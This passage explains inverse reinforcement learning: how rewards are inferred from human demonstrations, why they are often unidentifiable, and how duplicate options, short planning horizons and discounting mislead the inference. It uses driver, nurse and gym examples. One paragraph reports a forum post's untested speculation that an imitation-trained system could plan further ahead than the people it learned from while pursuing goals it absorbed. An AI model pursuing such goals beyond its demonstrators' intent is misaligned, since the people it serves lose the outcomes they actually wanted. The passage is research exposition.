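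Bobu and colleagues tested this on 77 people, who chose a route around an obstacle on a computer screen. One group saw one good route on each side, and 47.5% of them went left. The other group saw the same left-hand route and three similar routes on the right. Based on the first group's choices, the Boltzmann model predicted that 23% of the second group would go left, but 41% did. The researchers' own model, LESS, predicted 47.5%. The second group had only 37 people, but their choices were enough to reject the Boltzmann prediction. They did not reject the LESS prediction.

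The error matters when an observer infers rewards from choices. Suppose the left-hand road at a junction has three identical lanes and the right-hand road has one. A driver who considers the roads equal takes each road half the time and uses any lane. If the observer counts four options, the model predicts she will go right only a quarter of the time. To explain why she goes right half the time, the observer has to assign the right-hand road a reward that is higher by ln 3, about 1.1. With 100 journeys the standard error is again 0.2, so a difference that comes entirely from counting lanes would look like strong evidence of a preference.

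LESS gives each option less weight the more similar options it has around it, so the three lanes together count for about as much as one road. But it needs a list of features to judge similarity, and it treats routes with identical features as "practically equivalent". That is reasonable for lanes, but it would be a mistake for a patient's two arms if the features included the ease of drawing blood and left out the chance of a later operation.

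The correction did not always make results more consistent, either. Bobu and colleagues had 12 people guide a robot arm carrying a coffee mug, and repeated the inference with different random samples of the routes the arm could have taken. LESS usually gave more consistent results than the Boltzmann model when they used one demonstration at a time and small samples, but its results were less consistent when they combined all 12 people's demonstrations.

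Near-duplicates also affect the training of language models. Developers ask people to compare pairs of answers, then fit a reward function to their judgements using the two-option version of the Boltzmann formula. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that, in an idealised case, the fitted reward ranks answers by how often each would beat an answer drawn at random from the pool. If the pool contains ten rewordings of one answer, beating that answer counts ten times. When people disagree about what makes a good answer, the number of rewordings can therefore affect the rewards of the other answers.

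Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, proved that the standard method has this weakness and that giving less weight to similar answers removes it. They compared the two methods on answers to a single prompt, using language models in place of human judges. Adding near-duplicate answers changed the standard method's rewards significantly more than the weighted version's.

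### What mistakes can reveal

An observer who models the demonstrator correctly can sometimes learn more from her mistakes than from perfect choices. Suppose the observer already knows that z is −10 and wants to find out about a small bonus b, between −1 and 1, on the first step of the right-hand road. A driver who takes the best route always goes left, since the right-hand total is at most −7, so the observer learns nothing about b. The two-step driver's short horizon makes her choose a much worse route on some journeys, but she goes right if b is positive and left if it is negative, so the observer learns whether she likes the bonus.

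Chan and colleagues found the same effect in a driving simulator. A simulated driver's goal was to move into a lane between two slower cars, and the observer had to work out which of four weights the driver gave to maintaining speed. The researchers measured the *information gain*, which is the reduction in the observer's uncertainty about the weight. The observer knew the driver's planning horizon in each case.

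| Driver's planning horizon | Information gain | Share of the initial uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 0.696 | 50% |
| 5 steps | 0.562 | 41% |
| 7 steps | 0.004 | 0.3% |

With the longest horizon, the driver merged in much the same way however much she cared about speed. With shorter horizons, she left the road to overtake if she cared enough about speed and merged if she did not, so the observer could distinguish drivers who cared a lot about speed from those who cared less. Chan and colleagues also tried eight kinds of irrationality in small, randomly generated problems. For seven of them, at least one degree of irrationality made the rewards easier to infer than perfect rationality did.

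The frequency of random mistakes may show how much a choice matters. A perfect driver goes left every time, whether the right-hand road is worse by 9 or by 10. A far-sighted Boltzmann-rational driver goes left with odds of about 8,100 to 1 in the first case and 22,000 to 1 in the second. Chan and colleagues prove that in some problems an observer can learn nothing about the reward from perfect behaviour but can identify it completely from Boltzmann-rational behaviour. But the proof assumes the observer knows the exact probability of each action. At the junction, an observer would need tens of thousands of journeys to see enough right turns to tell 9 from 10.

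Similarly, if a person compares two sequences of events and always prefers the better one, her answers reveal only their order. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) shows that Boltzmann-type mistakes also reveal how far apart the sequences are, but that many other kinds of mistake would not. Abdel Sadek and colleagues reach a related result for people who are still learning. If the observer knows only that a person's average loss per step shrinks towards zero, the observer can learn at most which action is best for her. If her choices settle into a Boltzmann pattern, the observer can also estimate the size of her rewards.

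A change in behaviour can be informative even when the choice makes no difference to the outcome. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) gives the example of a person with two actions, each equally likely to bring an apple or a banana. If she knows this, her choices reveal nothing about which fruit she likes. If she is still learning and judges each action by what it brought last time, her first choice also reveals nothing, but her later choices can. If the first action brings an apple and she then tends to repeat it, the observer can infer that she likes apples, because she wrongly thinks the action caused the apple.

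All these gains depend on knowing what kind of mistake the person makes. When Giles and Chan treated a demonstrator who was still learning as one who had finished, or the reverse, the probability they assigned to her true rewards barely rose above its starting value of 4%. In many simulations by Chan and colleagues, though, knowing the type of irrationality but not its degree still gave better results than assuming Boltzmann rationality.

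At the two-route junction, however, the observer also needs to know how short-sighted the driver is. An observer who knows that she is short-sighted but thinks she sees three steps ahead instead of two will assume that she has seen the −10. The observer will then estimate the difference between the roads as 0, with a standard error of 0.2, the same result as assuming that she could see the whole way.

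## What unlimited demonstrations reveal about the reward

Suppose now that the observer's model of the demonstrator is correct. The demonstrator looks as far ahead as she needs to and knows where every action leads, and the observer knows how she turns long-run values into choices. The observer also has unlimited demonstrations, so knows exactly how often she takes each action in each situation. A reward function is *identifiable* if these data determine it. Usually they do not, because her choices depend on the sum of an action's immediate reward and the value of what follows, and the observer cannot tell how much each contributes.

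### A demonstrator who always takes the best action

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who introduced IRL, published a test in 2000 for whether a reward function explains the policy of someone who always acts for the best. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate it for rewards that depend only on the situation:

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0, for every action a

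R lists the reward of each situation. P_π is a table of the chances of moving from each situation to each other one under the demonstrator's policy, and P_a is the same table for someone who always takes action a. I is the identity matrix, which leaves a list unchanged. The expression (I − γP_π)⁻¹R gives the long-run value of each situation by adding up the discounted rewards the demonstrator can expect from there if she keeps following her policy. Multiplying it by P_π − P_a gives the difference in average value between the situations her policy leads to next and those action a would lead to. A reward function explains her policy if, wherever she is, no other action would take her somewhere better on average.

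A constant reward always passes. If every situation brings a reward of 5, then every situation has the same long-run value, so no action leads anywhere better or worse, and the left-hand side is 0 for every action. Someone with this reward is indifferent between all her options, so any choice she makes is optimal.

Amin and Singh point out that further experiments cannot rule out a constant reward, since it explains the demonstrator's behaviour in any other environment too. A better method could not reliably recognise indifference either, because an indifferent person may happen to behave exactly like someone with strong preferences. A method that always recognised the indifferent person would misread the other. Amin and Singh therefore count a method as successful if it finds the true reward whenever that reward is not constant, and accept any answer when it is. This definition is sensible,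 but a method can meet it and still be wrong about a wholly indifferent demonstrator. If a nurse does not care which arm she uses but always uses the right one out of habit, the method may infer that she prefers it.

They also ignore differences of scale. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four situations lead to the same behaviour in every environment as rewards of 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1.

If rewards can depend on actions as well as situations, another explanation fits any perfect demonstrator, which is that she receives a fixed positive reward for whatever she does and nothing for anything else.

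### A demonstrator whose choices vary

Variation in her choices gives the observer more to work with. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study a demonstrator who collects rewards plus a bonus for keeping her choices varied. The bonus is λ (lambda) times the *entropy* of her policy, a measure of how unpredictable it is. Her best policy is then a version of the Boltzmann rule, with λ equal to 1/β:

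π(a|s) = exp([Q(s, a) − V(s)] / λ)

Here Q and V include the bonuses she expects later. Economists use a different model, in which unseen influences explain the variation. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that the two models produce exactly the same behaviour under standard assumptions, so the results below apply to both.

The reward follows in two steps. Taking logarithms gives λ log π(a|s) = Q(s, a) − V(s). And Q(s, a) is the immediate reward, which Cao and colleagues call f(s, a), plus the discounted value of the next situation. Rearranging, and writing v for the value function, gives the formula in their Theorem 1:

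f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) − γE[v(s′)] + v(s)

An observer can let v assign any number to each situation, and the formula will produce exactly one reward function under which the observed policy is best and those numbers are the true long-run values.

The first term, λ log π(a|s), depends on how often she takes the action, and it is the only term that comes from her choices. Logarithms of probabilities are negative and are closer to zero for more common actions, so those actions get higher rewards, other things being equal.

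The second term subtracts the value of wherever the action leads. The more valuable the observer assumes a road's destination to be, the less reward the turn itself needs to explain why she takes it.

The last term, v(s), is the same for every action in a situation, so it doesn't affect the choice there. It makes up for what the second term subtracted from the actions that led to this situation.

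So much freedom remains because the reward has more unknowns than the policy can determine. With n situations and k actions in each, there are n × k rewards to find. The policy supplies only n × (k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each situation must add up to 1. That leaves n unknowns, one for each situation, and these are the values of v.

Cao and colleagues tried this on a random problem with 10 situations and 5 actions, which has 50 unknown rewards but only 40 independent probabilities in its policy. They gave a fitting program the exact policy and transition probabilities, and started it from six random points. The rewards it found reproduced the policy almost perfectly but did not match the true ones. More demonstrations would not have helped, because the program already had all the information they could provide.

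Any two reward functions that explain the same policy in this model differ by Φ(s) − γE[Φ(s′)], where Φ (phi) is some function of the situation. This change is called *potential shaping*, and Φ is the potential. It works like a loan. If a driver receives 10 on entering a road and repays 10 on leaving it, the road is no more attractive than before. With discounting, she repays the 10 with interest. Kang's proof is short. Shaping raises the long-run value of every action in a situation by the same amount, Φ(s), and her choice there depends only on the differences between those values.

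### Treating the demonstrator as myopic

The simplest choice is to set v to zero everywhere. Each action's reward is then λ times the logarithm of how often she takes it, so the reward holds no more than a record of what she did. Rawat and Rust call this a trivial estimator because it fits any behaviour perfectly. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) proves that if an observer considers only rewards of this form, a standard kind of IRL becomes equivalent to fitting the policy directly, as behavioural cloning does.

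Someone with these rewards would not need to look ahead, because nothing she did now would change the total she could expect later. Cao and colleagues remark that many IRL methods implicitly assume the demonstrator is myopic in this sense. Their example is maximum-entropy IRL, which assumes that a whole demonstration becomes exponentially more likely as its total reward increases. They argue that this implicitly makes the probability of each action depend only on its immediate reward, which is the same as assuming a constant v. They add that the model matches their far-sighted demonstrator when every action has only one possible result, so the criticism applies mainly when results depend on chance. At the two-route junction, each road leads to a definite end, so a method that evaluates whole routes does take the −10 into account.

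A newer method, adversarial IRL, is designed to learn the division between reward and future value instead of assuming one. It trains a classifier to tell the demonstrator's steps from the machine's own, and the classifier's score combines a reward part and a potential part. Kang shows that even if training succeeds completely, the score equals log π(a|s), which the observer could have found by counting the demonstrator's choices. Separating the two parts correctly requires four further conditions: the reward must depend only on the situation, each action must always have the same result in a given situation, the situations must be well enough connected and covered by the data, and training must reach its exact optimum.

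### An invented taste for the right-hand road

For a journey of fixed length, the formula stays the same except that v can change from step to step and must end at whatever final reward the observer knows of. Take λ = 1 and γ = 1. The driver goes each way half the time, so both turns have a first term of ln 0.5:

f(left) = ln 0.5 − v(left road) + v(junction)

f(right) = ln 0.5 − v(right road) + v(junction)

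Subtracting one line from the other gives

f(left) + v(left road) = f(right) + v(right road)

The even split therefore shows only that the two sums are equal, not how much of each sum comes from the turn and how much from the road beyond it.

Earlier, the observer knew that the turns themselves bring no reward, so the only unknown was z, the reward at the end of the right-hand road. Without that knowledge, the reward for turning right, now called b, is also unknown. The left route is worth 2 and the right route is worth b + 2 + z, so the even split implies only that b + z = 0.

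| Reward for turning right (b) | Reward at the end of the road (z) | Total for the right route | Predicted share of right turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 50% |
| 10 | −10 | 2 | 50% |
| −5 | 5 | 2 | 50% |

Now suppose the observer learns from a map that z is −10. Only the second row is left, so the observer has to conclude that the driver likes turning right exactly enough to cancel the loss.

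If she really is far-sighted, this reasoning is sound. She knows about the −10 and still takes the road half the time, so something about turning right must be worth 10 to her, perhaps because her sister lives on the corner. But a driver who looks only two steps ahead would leave exactly the same record without liking right turns at all. If she is that driver, an observer who assumed, before looking at the map, that turns bring nothing was right about her tastes but wrong about the road. After looking at the map, the observer is right about the road but wrongly infers that she likes turning right.

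Similarly, suppose an observer knows that a needle in the non-dominant arm may deprive a patient of a fistula, assumes that the nurses know it too, and sees them use both arms equally. The observer would have to conclude that the nurses gain something from using that arm that makes up for the damage.

The split does not have to be even. In general, the inferred liking is b = 10 + ln(P(right)/P(left)).

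| Share of journeys on which she turns right | Inferred liking for turning right |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 10 |
| 1 in 10 | 7.8 |
| 1 in 100 | 5.4 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.1 |
| 1 in 22,000 | 0 |

Even if a driver turned right only once in a hundred journeys, the observer would infer a liking of 5.4, more than the two pleasant steps on either road combined. These numbers depend on λ, which the observer has to know in advance. With λ = 2, the observer would infer a liking of only 0.8 for the same driver, but still 10 for one who turned right half the time.

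### When the ambiguity is harmless

Skalse and colleagues work out exactly which reward functions remain possible for different kinds of demonstrator. If the demonstrator acts perfectly and sometimes takes each of the best actions, her policy determines the reward up to *optimality-preserving* changes. To make such a change, the observer picks any value for each situation, then sets the rewards so that her actions achieve exactly that value and all other actions fall short of it by any amount.

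A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator's policy narrows down the reward further. It determines the reward up to potential shaping and shifts of reward between possible next situations that keep the average the same. These shifts are possible when rewards depend on what happens next as well as on the situation and action, and they don't change her behavior because only the average affects her choice. Suppose one blood draw in ten leaves a bruise. A reward of −10 for a bruise and 0 otherwise averages −1 per draw, as does a reward of −1 whatever happens, so the nurse would behave identically under both.

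These results assume that the observer knows the policy in every situation, but recordings cover only the situations the demonstrator reaches. A Boltzmann-rational driver eventually tries every road she can get to, but a perfect driver may never enter the right-hand road, so her recordings constrain the rewards along it very little.

This ambiguity is often harmless. Skalse and colleagues consider an ambiguity harmless for a given purpose if every reward function that fits the data would serve that purpose equally well. If a machine will use the reward only to find the best policy in the same environment, it can use any of these functions, because the same actions are best under all of them. At the unchanged junction, for example, the two routes are equally good whether b = 0 and z = 0 or b = 10 and z = −10, so the machine could take either road in both cases.

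Two values of b that both fit the old journeys perfectly can lead to different choices when the environment changes. Suppose a flood diverts the right turn onto a different road, whose steps are known to total −5. A machine that had settled on b = 10 would value the right turn at 10 − 5 = 5 and the left at 2, so it would turn right. If b is really 0, it would get −5 when it could have had 2. A machine that had settled on b = 0 would go left.

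Theorem 4.2 of Skalse and colleagues shows that behaviour in one environment places no limit on the average rewards, in a new environment, of actions whose results differ between the two. Whatever average rewards we choose for those actions in the new environment, some reward function produces them and still has the same average rewards as the true one in the old environment. That reward function therefore explains the same behaviour in the old environment.

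In the blood draw example, let x be the reward for a draw that leaves no bruise and y the reward for one that does. In the old clinic, the observer knows only that 0.9x + 0.1y = −1. In a new clinic, half of all draws leave a bruise, so the average reward is 0.5x + 0.5y.

| Reward without a bruise | Reward with a bruise | Average in the old clinic | Average in the new clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10 | −1 | −5 |
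| −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| −2 | 8 | −1 | 3 |

Choosing x differently can produce any new average. The theorem relies on rewards that depend on the next situation. If the observer can rule those out, this kind of change is no longer possible, but potential shaping still is. The flooded junction shows that shaping alone can mislead a machine.

Economists face this problem when they predict the effects of an untried policy. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark's tax on new cars, which has long been among the highest in the world and has varied too little for past data to show what a cut would do. Economists therefore estimated what car buyers want and then simulated lower taxes. Two reward functions that fit the old behaviour equally well can predict different behaviour after a policy change, although Rawat and Rust also cite work showing that some predictions are the same with either function.

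### Watching in more than one environment

A second set of demonstrations under different conditions can separate immediate from future reward. Suppose turning right really does bring a bonus of b = 2, and z is −10. Two far-sighted drivers share these rewards but discount the future differently, and the observer knows both discount factors.

| | Patient driver (γ = 0.95) | Impatient driver (γ = 0.25) |
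|---|---|---|
| Weight of the final step (γ³) | 0.857 | 0.016 |
| Value of right minus value of left | −6.57 | 1.84 |
| Share of right turns | 0.14% | 86% |

The patient driver nearly always avoids the bad end, while the impatient one usually turns right for the bonus. Their log odds give two equations, b + 0.857z = −6.57 for the patient driver and b + 0.016z = 1.84 for the impatient one. Infinitely many pairs of b and z satisfy either equation alone, but only b = 2 and z = −10 satisfy both.

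Cao and colleagues prove a general version. If two demonstrators share a reward function but differ in their discount factors or in where their actions lead, and the two problems are different enough, then at most one reward function fits both, apart from an added constant. With n situations and k actions, the observer has n × k equations for 2n unknown values, which is usually more than enough information. In the random problem with 10 situations, they added a second policy with a discount factor of 0.25 to the first, which had a discount factor of 0.95. The fitting program then recovered the true rewards up to a constant, with errors about a tenth as large as before.

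*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives a test that a computer can run to check whether two environments are different enough. The observer stacks the transition tables of both environments into one large matrix and computes its rank, the number of independent equations it contains. For n situations, the rank must be 2n − 1, one less than the number of unknowns, because the demonstrations never determine the constant. In 100 random problems with 18 situations, the rank was 35 every time, as required. The test also worked on a grid of 100 squares, both when the demonstrators' moves went astray at different rates and when only their discount factors differed.

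Amin and Singh let the observer design the environments. If the observer can choose where every action leads, the number of experiments needed to identify the reward as fully as possible grows only logarithmically. An experimenter might be able to do this with a mouse in a maze, but can't rebuild a city for each driver. Rolland and colleagues suggest a more practical approach, watching one person adapt as her surroundings change.

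Some rewards stay hidden no matter how many environments the observer sees. Rolland and colleagues prove that this happens whenever part of the situation, such as the weather, changes independently of what the demonstrator does. A driver may prefer sunny days to rainy ones, but her driving doesn't reveal this because it can't affect the weather. For the same reason, not knowing her preference is usually harmless.

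They also show that a machine can act well in a new environment without knowing the full reward, if demonstrations from that environment would not have narrowed the possible rewards any further. On a grid with changing wind, demonstrations from four people who had faced different winds were enough for the machine to act optimally under a new wind pattern, even though the rewards it inferred were not the true ones.

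All these methods work because behaviour changes when circumstances do. The behaviour of a driver who chooses arbitrarily in every environment doesn't change. If the patient and the impatient driver both go each way half the time, the equations become b + 0.857z = 0 and b + 0.016z = 0, and the only solution is b = 0 and z = 0.

The general theorem gives the same answer. If two demonstrators choose evenly among all their options everywhere, and their environments are different enough, only a constant reward function fits both. That conclusion is correct if the demonstrators are indifferent, but false if they choose evenly because neither thinks about the third step. In that case, the second environment makes the inference worse. With one environment, the observer still had to consider b = 10 with z = −10, but the second leads them to rule out every reward function in which the end of the road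 matters.

A second environment can at least expose the mistake if the observer knows from another source how the roads end. Suppose the right-hand road ends in −10 in one town and −4 in another, and the driver splits her journeys evenly in both. Her choices imply a liking for turning right of 10 in the first town and 4 in the second. No single reward function fits both towns, so the observer learns that the model of the driver is wrong.

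A deadline can make the reward identifiable, as a second environment can. On the last step of a task, the demonstrator's choice depends only on immediate reward, and her earlier choices then show how she weighs later rewards. Cao and colleagues prove that such demonstrations identify the reward up to a constant if the reward for an action is the same at every step, the observer knows the final reward, and the demonstrator can reach every situation by sufficiently varied paths. In their example with three situations, seven steps are enough. But a demonstrator who chooses all actions equally often, whether one step or fifty remain, would again look indifferent to everything.

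### Known payoffs and simple rewards

Economists often supply the missing information with an *anchor*, an option in each situation whose payoff they already know. In Rust's well-known study of bus maintenance, the anchor is replacing the engine, because the price of an engine is part of the model. One known payoff per situation supplies exactly the n numbers that the policy does not determine.

Kang sets out the calculation for an anchor with a payoff of zero and λ = 1. The log odds of each action against the anchor show how much more or less that action is worth in the long run. The anchor itself brings nothing now, so its value is entirely the discounted value of what follows. This gives an equation in which only V is unknown:

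V(s) = γE[V(s′)] − ln π(anchor|s)

This average is over the situations that follow the anchor. The equation has one solution. Once the observer has V, the formula of Cao and colleagues gives every remaining reward.

Kang describes the anchor as a normalisation, not a restriction, because it does not rule out any pattern of behaviour. Rawat and Rust call the assumption "far from innocuous". Both are right. Any policy is compatible with any anchor, so a false anchor never worsens the fit. But it produces false rewards, and predictions based on those rewards can fail when the environment changes.

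Even a true anchor gives a false result if the choice is arbitrary for a reason the model leaves out. Once the driver has turned, she has only one way to go at each step, so anchoring those situations means stating every reward along both roads, including z. The observer also sets the reward for the left turn to 0, leaving b as the only unknown. The two-step driver's even split then gives b = 10, a taste she doesn't have, if z is set to its correct value of −10, but b = 0, which happens to be right, if z is wrongly set to 0.

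Another option is to assume that rewards are simple, as Rolland and colleagues do when they consider rewards built from a short list of known features. They tested this on a model of a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity varies beyond its control. With 400 situations, the matrix had a rank of 552 but identification required 799, so two demonstrators were not enough. When the researchers assumed the reward combined three features (sales, remaining capital and investment), the same two demonstrators were enough to identify it exactly.

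An observer without such a list can prefer *sparse* rewards, which have as few non-zero entries as possible, or use some other rule to pick one candidate. In *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025) use a least-squares rule to select a single reward function, and they acknowledge that this does not remove the ambiguity. At the junction, the sparsest pair with b + z = 0 is b = 0 and z = 0. An observer who prefers sparse rewards would therefore leave out the −10, because the driver's behaviour can be explained without it.

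A stricter assumption is that rewards depend only on where the driver is, not on which way she turns. That forces b to be 0, which rules out the invented taste. Cao and colleagues show that some policies cannot come from any reward function of this kind. The even split is one of them if the observer already knows the reward of every stretch of both roads, including the −10. The observer then knows that some assumption is false, but not whether the driver lacks foresight, doesn't know the road, or has feelings about turning right.

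## When the demonstrator is short-sighted or mistaken

An observer who knows that the driver looks only two steps ahead can explain her even split without assuming that she likes right turns. But a correct model of her planning doesn't by itself reveal what she would want if she could see the whole road. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2025) work out how much an observer can learn from people who weigh the future in almost any way.

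They describe a person's attitude to time with a *discount function* d(t), the weight she gives to a reward t steps away. An immediate reward has a weight of 1, and all weights are in the range from 0 to 1.

| Kind of discounting | Formula | Weights at 0, 1, 2 and 3 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential, γ = 0.9 | γᵗ | 1, 0.9, 0.81, 0.73 |
| Hyperbolic, k = 1 | 1/(1 + kt) | 1, 0.5, 0.33, 0.25 |
| Bounded planning, n = 2 | 1 up to step n, then 0 | 1, 1, 1, 0 |

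The last row describes the driver at the junction. The turn is at step 0, the two pleasant steps are at 1 and 2, and the −10 is at step 3, where its weight is 0. Skalse and Abate are mainly interested in hyperbolic discounting, because much behavioural research suggests that it describes people better than exponential discounting does. Most of their results cover all three kinds.

### Preferences that change along the way

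In the main example, a person can buy a gym membership or go home. If she buys it, she can exercise or go home, and if she exercises, she later enjoys the benefits. Buying brings −1, exercising −16, enjoying the benefits 30 and going home 0. She discounts hyperbolically with k = 1.

Before she buys, joining and exercising is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, which is better than going home. Once she is at the gym, the only change is that each remaining reward is one step closer, but exercising is now worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is better. Exponential discounting is the only kind of discounting that never produces such reversals.

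Her best behaviour is therefore unclear, and Skalse and Abate define three types of person. A *resolute* person keeps to the preferences she had at the start, so she joins and exercises. A *naive* person makes the plan that looks best now, without realising she will change her mind, so she joins and then goes home. A *sophisticated* person foresees that she would not exercise, so she never joins.

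An observer who assumes exponential discounting would misread two of them. Joining and then going home costs the naive person 1 and brings her no benefit, so the observer would have to conclude that she likes buying memberships. The sophisticated person behaves just like someone who gets no benefit from being fit.

### Different wishes behind the same behaviour

Suppose the observer avoids these errors and knows both the person's type and her discount function. Skalse and Abate define a Boltzmann version of each type and ask which reward functions would produce the same policy. They assume unlimited data and an *episodic* environment, where every journey ends within a fixed number of steps. For naive and sophisticated people, the policy determines the reward up to a form of potential shaping adapted to the person's discounting. They leave the resolute case open.

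That ambiguity matters if a machine is meant to look further ahead than she does, because then it has to combine her rewards with a different discount function. Theorem 8 concerns this step. Let d₁ be the person's discount function, d₂ the machine's, and |S| the number of situations. Unless d₁(t) = d₂(t) for every delay t up to |S| − 1, there is an episodic environment in which every reward function R₁ has a rival R₂ such that

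f(R₁, d₁) = f(R₂, d₁), but g(R₁, d₂) ≠ g(R₂, d₂)

Here f(R₁, d₁) is the policy of a person with those rewards and that discount function. The letters f and g can each stand for any of the three types, with any amount of Boltzmann randomness. The person would behave identically under both reward functions, but the machine would not. The theorem also shows that unless the person discounts exponentially, the rival reward function can make different actions optimal for an exponential discounter.

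The proof uses an environment where the person makes one decision: finish immediately or enter a long corridor with no further choices. The rival reward function adds x to the reward for finishing and x/d₁(t) to a reward t steps down the corridor. Under her weights, both options gain x in value, so she behaves as before. Under the machine's weights, the corridor gains x · d₂(t)/d₁(t) instead of x, so a large enough x (positive or negative) reverses which option is better.

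This construction fails for a bounded planner beyond her horizon, because the proof divides by d₁(t), which is 0 there. In that case, the rival can simply change any reward in the corridor beyond her horizon and leave everything else alone, as when z changes from −10 to 0 at the junction.

Theorem 8 guarantees only that some troublesome environment exists. Theorem 9 covers nearly all episodic environments, namely those in which the person's choice of action can make at least one situation, other than the end, more or less likely. It needs a stronger condition on the discount functions, which is that d₁(1)/d₁(0) differs from d₂(1)/d₂(0). Since d(0) is always 1, this means that the person and the machine give different weights to the next step. Under these conditions, every reward function again has a rival that produces the same behaviour in the person but different behaviour in the machine.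 If the person's weight for the next step also differs from γ, a rival exists with different optimal actions under exponential discounting at γ.

The proof shows how to construct the rival. In the gym example, this means adding 20 to the reward for buying a membership and subtracting 40 from the reward for each option at the gym.

| Reward | Original | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Buy a membership | −1 | 19 |
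| Exercise | −16 | −56 |
| Go home from the gym | 0 | −40 |
| Enjoy the benefits | 30 | 30 |
| Go home without joining | 0 | 0 |
| Undiscounted total for joining and exercising | 13 | −7 |

At the start, the person counts the −40 at half its value, so it cancels the extra 20. At the gym, both options are worse by 40, so her choice doesn't change. She therefore behaves the same way under both reward functions, whether she is resolute, naive or sophisticated. But a patient adviser who counted every reward in full should urge her to join and exercise in the original case, and to stay at home in the rival case, where she enjoys signing up and hates the gym.

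Theorem 9 does not apply to the two-step driver if the machine does not discount, because the driver and the machine then both give the next step a weight of 1. It would apply if the machine used γ = 0.95.

Both theorems allow any rewards. They prove that a rival exists, but not that a learning method would choose it or that it would remain possible if the observer knew more about the rewards. An observer who knew that going home always brings 0 could rule out the rival in the table, but not every other rival. If the observer also knew that the benefits are worth 30, one reward would be fixed in each situation, leaving only the original.

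### A toll exit just before the loss

Suppose the right-hand road has an exit at its final step, where the driver can pay a toll of 1 to avoid the −10. From the junction, this step is still beyond her horizon. Both roads total 2 over the part she considers, so she continues to split her journeys evenly. But when she reaches the exit, the loss is within her horizon, so she compares −10 with −1 and pays the toll.

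If a learner knows the map, the driver's horizon and every reward except z, the reward for staying on the road at the end, it can learn nothing about z from her turns at the junction. It can learn about z from her payment, because a driver who takes the better option in front of her would pay 1 only if she would lose at least 1 by driving on. If she is never indifferent when she pays, the loss must exceed 1.

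The learner can then plan backwards from the exit. The best possible outcome there is −1, so the right-hand route is worth 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, while the left is worth 2. The learner should go left every time, although half of the journeys it learned from went right. If the exit closes, the right-hand route is worth less than 1, so left is still better, and the learner can decide this without knowing how large the loss is.

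More records could narrow down the size of the loss. If the toll varied from day to day and the driver paid 9 but refused to pay 11, the loss would lie between 9 and 11. If the toll were fixed at 1 and the loss were 10, a Boltzmann-rational driver would pay with odds of e⁹ to 1, or about 8,100 to 1, so she would probably pay on all 50 of her right-hand journeys. If the loss were only 3.8, she would have about a 5% chance of paying every time, so 50 payments out of 50 suggest that the loss is larger than 3.8.

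This driver would also pay at an exit one or two steps before the last, where she could already see the loss. She does need to make some decision that affects the loss while it is within her horizon. Otherwise, she would behave identically for every value of z, however many journeys someone recorded. The original road offered no such decision, because after the turn she could only drive on.

In the blood-drawing example, someone else makes the later decision. A surgeon who rejects a scarred vein and accepts a less convenient one reveals that the scar matters. To use this evidence, the learner would need to know that a nurse's needle may have caused the scar, and would have to assume that the surgeon and the nurse want the same thing for the patient.

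### Why the exit helps despite the theorems

The learner's success does not contradict Skalse and Abate, because the learner uses knowledge that their theorems do not assume it has. The demonstrator's choice at the exit shows only the difference in value between driving on and paying, so another reward function could add 20 to both options without changing anything she does.

| Reward function | Drive on | Pay and leave | At the exit | At the junction | Better route overall |
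|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | −10 | −1 | She pays | Either way | Left, 2 against 1 |
| Rival | 10 | 19 | She pays | Either way | Right, 21 against 2 |

The learner ruled out the rival rewards by assuming that the toll costs exactly 1, on the same scale as the rewards on the left-hand road. This assumed price is an anchor of the kind economists use. If it is wrong, a machine that plans further ahead can do worse than the person it learned from. The driver goes right on half her journeys, but a machine with the rival rewards would go right on all of them.

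*Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, a short forum post, suggests that such a mismatch could arise by accident. A system trained only to imitate human decisions might learn an approximation of how a person plans but leave out the limit on how far ahead she looks. It would then look much further ahead than she does when pursuing whatever goals it had absorbed. The post reports no experiment and allows that such errors may be harmless.

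The learner also has to know whether the driver is naive, sophisticated or resolute. A naive driver reconsiders at each step, so she notices the loss when it gets close. A sophisticated driver would do the same here. But a resolute driver would keep the weights she had at the junction, which gave the final step no weight, so she would not care whether she paid.

A learner that wrongly assumes the demonstrator sees the whole road may at least detect its error. If she always took the best option, her right turns would imply that the end of the road costs nothing, but her toll payments would imply that it costs at least 1, and no value of z fits both. The learner could still explain her choices by assuming she has a taste for right turns worth 1, which would make up for the toll. That is smaller than the taste of 10 it would have needed without the exit, and the learner would still go left if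 the exit closed.

Finally, the driver must know what lies beyond the exit. If she looks ahead but believes the road ends harmlessly, she will keep her money and drive on. The learner would then conclude the loss is smaller than 1.

### Not caring and not knowing

Suppose a driver does look three steps ahead, and let p be the probability she gives to the bad ending on the right-hand road. She values that route at 2 + pz, so her choices can reveal only the product pz. If she takes each road equally often, pz is 0, either because she doesn't mind the ending (z = 0) or because she doesn't know about it (p = 0). If she is Boltzmann-rational and goes left on 73% of her journeys, pz is about −1. She might be certain of a loss of 1, or think there is a one-in-ten chance of a loss of 10.

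Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, argues that economists face this problem whenever they study people who act on partial information. His clearest example is the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers to split a sum of money and a responder accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, neither gets anything. Proposers often offer half, and experimental economists have interpreted this as a preference for fairness. But a selfish proposer might offer half because she expects the responder to reject anything less.

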